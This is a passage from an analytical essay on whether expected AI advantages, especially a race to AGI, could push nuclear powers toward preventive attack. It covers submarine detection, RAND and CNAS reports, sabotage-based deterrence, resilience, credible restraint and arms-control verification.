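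Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argued the opposite in a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help more with finding mobile launchers, because analysts already have more satellite images than they can study, and software can narrow the search area. But the defender can respond cheaply by driving the launchers faster, hiding them under netting, building decoys, or playing recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers.

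An attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. The table assumes that success against each weapon is independent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all of 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice, the chances of finding each submarine would not be independent, since a new sensor might find every submarine or a new decoy might fool every sensor. That could raise the chance of complete success, but an attacker can't test the whole operation beforehand. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would trust an AI system's report that every Chinese weapon had been located.

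On present evidence, Pimpale's case is weaker than the opposing one for large and varied arsenals, because it requires one state to keep a long lead in AI while building enormous systems that its rivals can see and try to counter. His case is stronger for a state with a few dozen missiles and no submarines at sea, which has much less room for error.

However, the danger may come before the capability. Winter-Levy points out that rivals could see a new network of underwater sensors, but not a sudden improvement in the software that analyses existing intelligence. A government might therefore miss a real window, or fear one that does not exist. Pimpale expects governments that merely believe their weapons are becoming vulnerable to build more of them and to rely more on launching at the first warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026)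 describes the same pressure to use the weapons or lose them, and reports one expert's warning that faster decisions would remove delays that help to calm a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that governments that fear for their weapons would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. A slow change in the balance would then create a motive for preemption, as the falling Soviet score did in the KGB's reasoning.

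### Counting weapons without locating them

The superpowers found a partial way to count each other's weapons without exposing every one. In 1972 they signed agreements that limited missile launchers and relied on satellites for verification, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A country can use satellites to count submarines in a shipyard or in port, but not to follow them on patrol. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, gave every missile an identifying number and let inspectors check samples at declared bases, but neither side had to report where its submarines were patrolling. The treaty expired in February 2026.

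AI could help preserve this separation. Software could compare inspection records with satellite photographs and report only whether the totals match, or release locations only after the launchers have moved. The two governments would still have to trust that nobody had kept the original images. But a system that follows every mobile launcher continuously provides both the count and the target list. This gives the launchers' owner a strong reason to hide them, and if it succeeds, its rival loses the count as well.

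## Advanced AI as the expected power shift

A government can fear a rival's progress in AI, as earlier governments feared their rivals' railways and atomic bombs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. If leaders expect a rival to gain a lasting advantage by building AGI first, they have a motive to attack before the rival builds it.

### Why a small lead can look like a closing window

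The best American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. With steady progress, that gap would mean little, because China would soon reach the same point. But AI systems now do much of the programming in AI research, and if they speed up the development of their successors, the same lag in months could become a much larger gap in capability. If capability doubles every *T* months and the trailing country follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable.

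| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The trailing country is six months behind in every row, but its leaders would probably feel much less safe in the last row. They might be wrong to feel that way, because capability has no agreed unit and 64 times the capability would not necessarily bring 64 times the military strength. Spies could also steal the leading model and close the gap immediately.

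A trailing government would most fear a rival gaining what Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let that rival get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, because the leader would also have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level. The trailing government might still attack if it believed that AI could provide one.

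### What a forecaster would have to know

AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing, and a laboratory can keep its best model to itself. Experts whose discussion appears in FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) thought the usual tests of AI models were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect the outcome of a war.

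Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of a model would still have to estimate its military value. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, political effects, and large-scale loss of control over the AI. Loss of control could weaken the country that developed AGI first. Stokes adds that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth and power without unacceptable sacrifices, and might fail. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks how a marginal lead in the best models becomes military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

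Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary by decades. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers put a 50 per cent chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. A few researchers say that AGI has already arrived. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AGI, so faster progress will not necessarily settle it. A government could therefore believe that its strategic window will close in twenty years, will close next year or has already closed.

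### RAND's assessment of the risk

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) built a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied it to AGI. They assumed that rapid technical progress continues and asked how governments would react. After examining three scenarios, they judged that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

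A state that already has AGI may be more likely to attack than a state that is behind, even though the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. Before anyone has AGI, an attacker has to act on a forecast about something it has never seen. A state that has AGI knows what the system can do, may have new weapons because of it, and can see what it would lose if a rival caught up. But the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, so a monopoly is not enough to cause war.

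The same judgement appears in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, the odds of preventive attack would rise most if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected rapid change and a durable advantage for the country that developed and adopted AGI first.

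Economic growth usually shifts the balance of power too slowly to cause war, but explosive growth would shift it fast enough to do so. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double, while one growing at 30 per cent takes less than three. Between nuclear powers, the belief in a decisive military advantage probably matters more than growth, because a rich country still cannot safely attack one that can retaliate.

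How quickly the trailing state expects power to shift affects whether it thinks it has time to arm, find allies or negotiate. How long it expects the leader's advantage to last affects how much it expects to lose by waiting. But even a brief lead would frighten the trailing state if the leader could use it to make a permanent gain, for example by destroying the trailing state's nuclear forces.

The four beliefs are not independent, because very rapid AI self-improvement could make all of them true. A leader who thinks such self-improvement is as likely as not might therefore put the chance that all four are true near 50 per cent. If the beliefs were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the combined chance would be about 6 per cent.

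According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

RAND has also observed such decisions in exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, where someone would be most likely to question the forecast. An exercise cannot show whether the belief caused the preference for aggression, since people who favour bold action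 may also be readier to believe in decisive advantages.

### What the 2026 CNAS report recommends

Stokes's report, published on 27 August 2026, does not forecast when AGI will arrive but assumes a world in which it is imminent or already exists. The fifth of his nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials would work out under what conditions and how they might try to prevent China from building it. He also recommends talking to China about AGI, tracking the performance of leading AI systems, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news story of 11 September, which translates as "Crazy proposal: USA should bomb China's AGI data centres", greatly overstates what he asks for.

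However, Stokes wants officials to consider measures that include bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". At an online event in early September, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures if China made a surprise breakthrough. The strikes could come before China had AGI. He acknowledged that they might lead to a full-scale war.

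| Date in 2026 | Where it appeared | What the United States should do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | CNAS | Hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene |
| Early September | Stokes's talk | Assess what intelligence would justify extreme measures |
| 4 September | Headline of Wilkins's article | Consider military strikes |
| 11 September | Headline in WinFuture | Bomb the data centres |

On 5 September, before the last of these headlines appeared, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and strike back at the American mainland as well as bases in Asia. The Taiwanese article that reported this, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), adds that Hu wanted to deter a war. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his article shows how quickly a proposal for an exercise can lead to a public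 threat.

The intelligence work that Stokes suggests has its own risk. A government needs to know how far a rival's AI has advanced, and his plan to track performance would help. But officers told to find evidence that would justify an attack are in a similar position to the KGB officers told to look for signs of a nuclear strike, and they may report whatever fits the request.

### Why leaders might hold back

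In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because a defender has many countermeasures, such as disconnecting its systems from networks, and an attacker could not rehearse its strike. In his view, even a country with a far larger economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so losing the race to AGI would be much less dangerous than the most alarming forecasts imply. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and undermine societies from within.

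In their interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani said that cyberattacks on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons were perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, but that an attacker could not test these attacks on the real target either.

Karl Mueller of RAND, in his own chapter, separates what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Fearon gives good technical reasons for a well-informed leader to wait, but a government that fears its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it will hold back for those reasons only if it accepts them. Mueller's distinction is therefore compatible with Fearon's arguments, and it explains why a frightened leader might not wait.

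Many leaders may not believe in a decisive moment. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of limits on what their industry can do. This is reassuring for now, but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders say in private or would think after several more years of fast progress.

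Leaders may also doubt that a strike would work. A bomb destroys computers, but not the knowledge of how to build a model or the copies of it stored elsewhere. The main effect is delay. If a project needs *R* more months at full capacity and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of its computing power, the project finishes late by

*R* × *f*/(1 − *f*)

| Computing power destroyed | Delay with 3 months' work left | Delay with 12 months' work left |
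|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 12 months |
| 67% | 6 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 12 months | 48 months |

Rebuilding would shorten the longer delays. To draw level, an attacker six months behind would need to destroy two-thirds of its rival's capacity if it struck three months before completion, but only a third if it struck a year before. It therefore gains most by attacking early, when it knows least about whether the project will succeed. If the attack puts it ahead, its rival then has the same reason to attack its data centres.

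### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that fear of sabotage could keep the peace, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would disable the project, at first perhaps by secretly corrupting the training of its models and in the extreme case by attacking its data centres. The targets could also include the energy supply, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Since every state would expect this, none would try. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness about what happens inside those centres.

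Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* casts doubt on this, arguing that much of a country's economic activity may come to depend on a few dozen very large sites. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 showed that such buildings are vulnerable. But Iran was already at war and hit sites outside the United States, which is a much smaller step than bombing a nuclear power's own territory.

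Covert sabotage is a more believable threat because, in Stokes's view as quoted by Wilkins, a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But it is a poor deterrent. If a training run fails, the target's engineers may blame their own software, and a threat the target never notices cannot change its plans. If the target does notice, it can protect its systems better next time.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM has no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side would study the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough. Suppose each government makes one assessment a month, with a 1 per cent chance each time of wrongly concluding that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Over three years the two governments would make 72 assessments, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51 per cent. A false alarm that led to a minor cyberattack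 might do little harm, but one that led to an air strike could start a war.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. During the Cold War, each superpower held back because a first strike could not prevent retaliation, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able and willing to strike first. He is more persuasive about air strikes than about sabotage in general, which rivals may attempt whether or not anyone adopts it as a doctrine.

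### Resilience

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Mazarr's similar plan includes dispersing, hiding and hardening data centres, preparing society to operate through disruption, and having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

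Resilience does not require anyone to know when AGI will arrive, which is its great advantage. It resembles Eisenhower's preference for a level of defence the country could sustain for years. It also makes falling behind less frightening, because a state that can absorb an attack and respond has less to lose from a rival's lead.

But a programme to protect data centres could also create a strategic window. If the United States announced that its sites would be secure in two years, a rival already considering an attack would have a reason to attack before then. Hiding sites would also make capability harder to judge, and a government that cannot see its rival's projects may assume the worst. Defences that do not depend on secrecy, such as spare electricity supplies and better computer security, avoid this second problem.

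### Credible restraint

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles, both forms of the commitment problem. Consequences that would deter a country from breaking a promise today may not deter it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Its leaders may also change, or their aims may change once domination becomes possible.

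Public promises are therefore unlikely to be enough, especially since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules governing AI models' behaviour, and changing who can authorise the use of the most powerful systems. The strongest measures would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival, but many of these depend on technology that does not yet exist.

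They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States will gain one or would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a rival attacks if it puts the chance of its own destruction above 20 per cent.

| What the rival believes | Doubtful rival | Alarmed rival |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive advantage is possible | 50% | 90% |
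| If so, the United States will gain it | 60% | 90% |
| If so, it will use it to destroy the rival | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of destruction | 15% | 41% |

The doubtful rival stays at peace without reassurance, but the alarmed one will attack unless American promises reduce its third belief from 50 per cent to below 25 per cent. Restraint is therefore most practical when there is little urgent need for it. It may still be worth attempting early, because a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs to trust the promises only until then.

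Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the promises covered private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

### Verifying an agreement on AI

Governments' interest in an agreement depends on how dangerous they think the race is. RAND analysts model the race as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks, which include losing control of AI, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and war. In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), both countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would give them more growth. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared risks that build up over time. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation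 on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

A simple game shows where these conclusions differ. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race. A country gets 10 if it races alone, 6 if neither races, 4 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that each country that races also imposes an expected loss of *L* on both countries through accidents and misuse.

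| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 − *L* | 4 − 2*L* |
| Hold back | 6 | −*L* |

If *L* is more than 4, each country does better by holding back, even if it doesn't trust the other. If *L* is less than 4, each will race unless an agreement stops it, and the agreement needs verification because both would gain by cheating. Two governments that disagree about the risk of accidents can therefore reach different conclusions about the same game.

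Limits on military AI would be hard to verify. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are often identical. To confirm that a system had no military use, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

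The cartel would help a government that feared a particular kind of AI weapon. It would help less against a general lead in AGI, since even a purely civilian system could speed up a country's economy and weapons research.

Governments could instead monitor computing power, because advanced chips come from few factories and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors might count the chips without seeing the models. But a fixed limit would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a country that obeyed the limit could train a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. Disclosing the location of every large data centre would also give rivals a list of targets. The same conflict between openness and security has prevented many older arms agreements.

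### Loud forecasts

American leaders and companies often describe AI as a contest with one winner. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University's press, Zweibelson calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the AGI race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

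These statements encourage the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash identified as most dangerous. In the example of the alarmed rival, confidence in a decisive American advantage raised the perceived chance of destruction from 15 to 41 per cent, even though the United States had not become more hostile. Forecasts aimed at American voters or investors can therefore make the government's promises less credible to Beijing. Companies that gain investment or lighter regulation from talk of a race bear little of that risk.

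The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of the change in American policy to around 2021 and 2022, when general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became concern about China. The idea that China might reach AGI first and gain unspecified advantages then began to shape policy. This is evidence that forecasts can influence governments, but not that they have brought any government close to an attack. Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of strategic defeat.

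Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes *Import AI*, sees a dilemma in RAND's findings, because telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make preventive attack more likely. He notes that most people would think it crazy not to tell them, but he does not think this fully resolves the dilemma. Withholding the forecasts would also carry risks, because officials would have no time to prepare defences or negotiate, and might panic when a new system appeared.

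In her chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Brundage objects that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Pressure to win is also likely to make them more secretive, so it may be hard to make a race both faster and more transparent.

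The content of a forecast probably matters more than whether anyone publishes it. A laboratory could report that its next model may do most AI research, but that it does not know how long a lead would last or whether nuclear forces would remain secure. That report would give a foreign government reason to prepare and to negotiate. The claim that the first country to build AGI will rule the rest, which present evidence does not support, gives that government a reason to attack.
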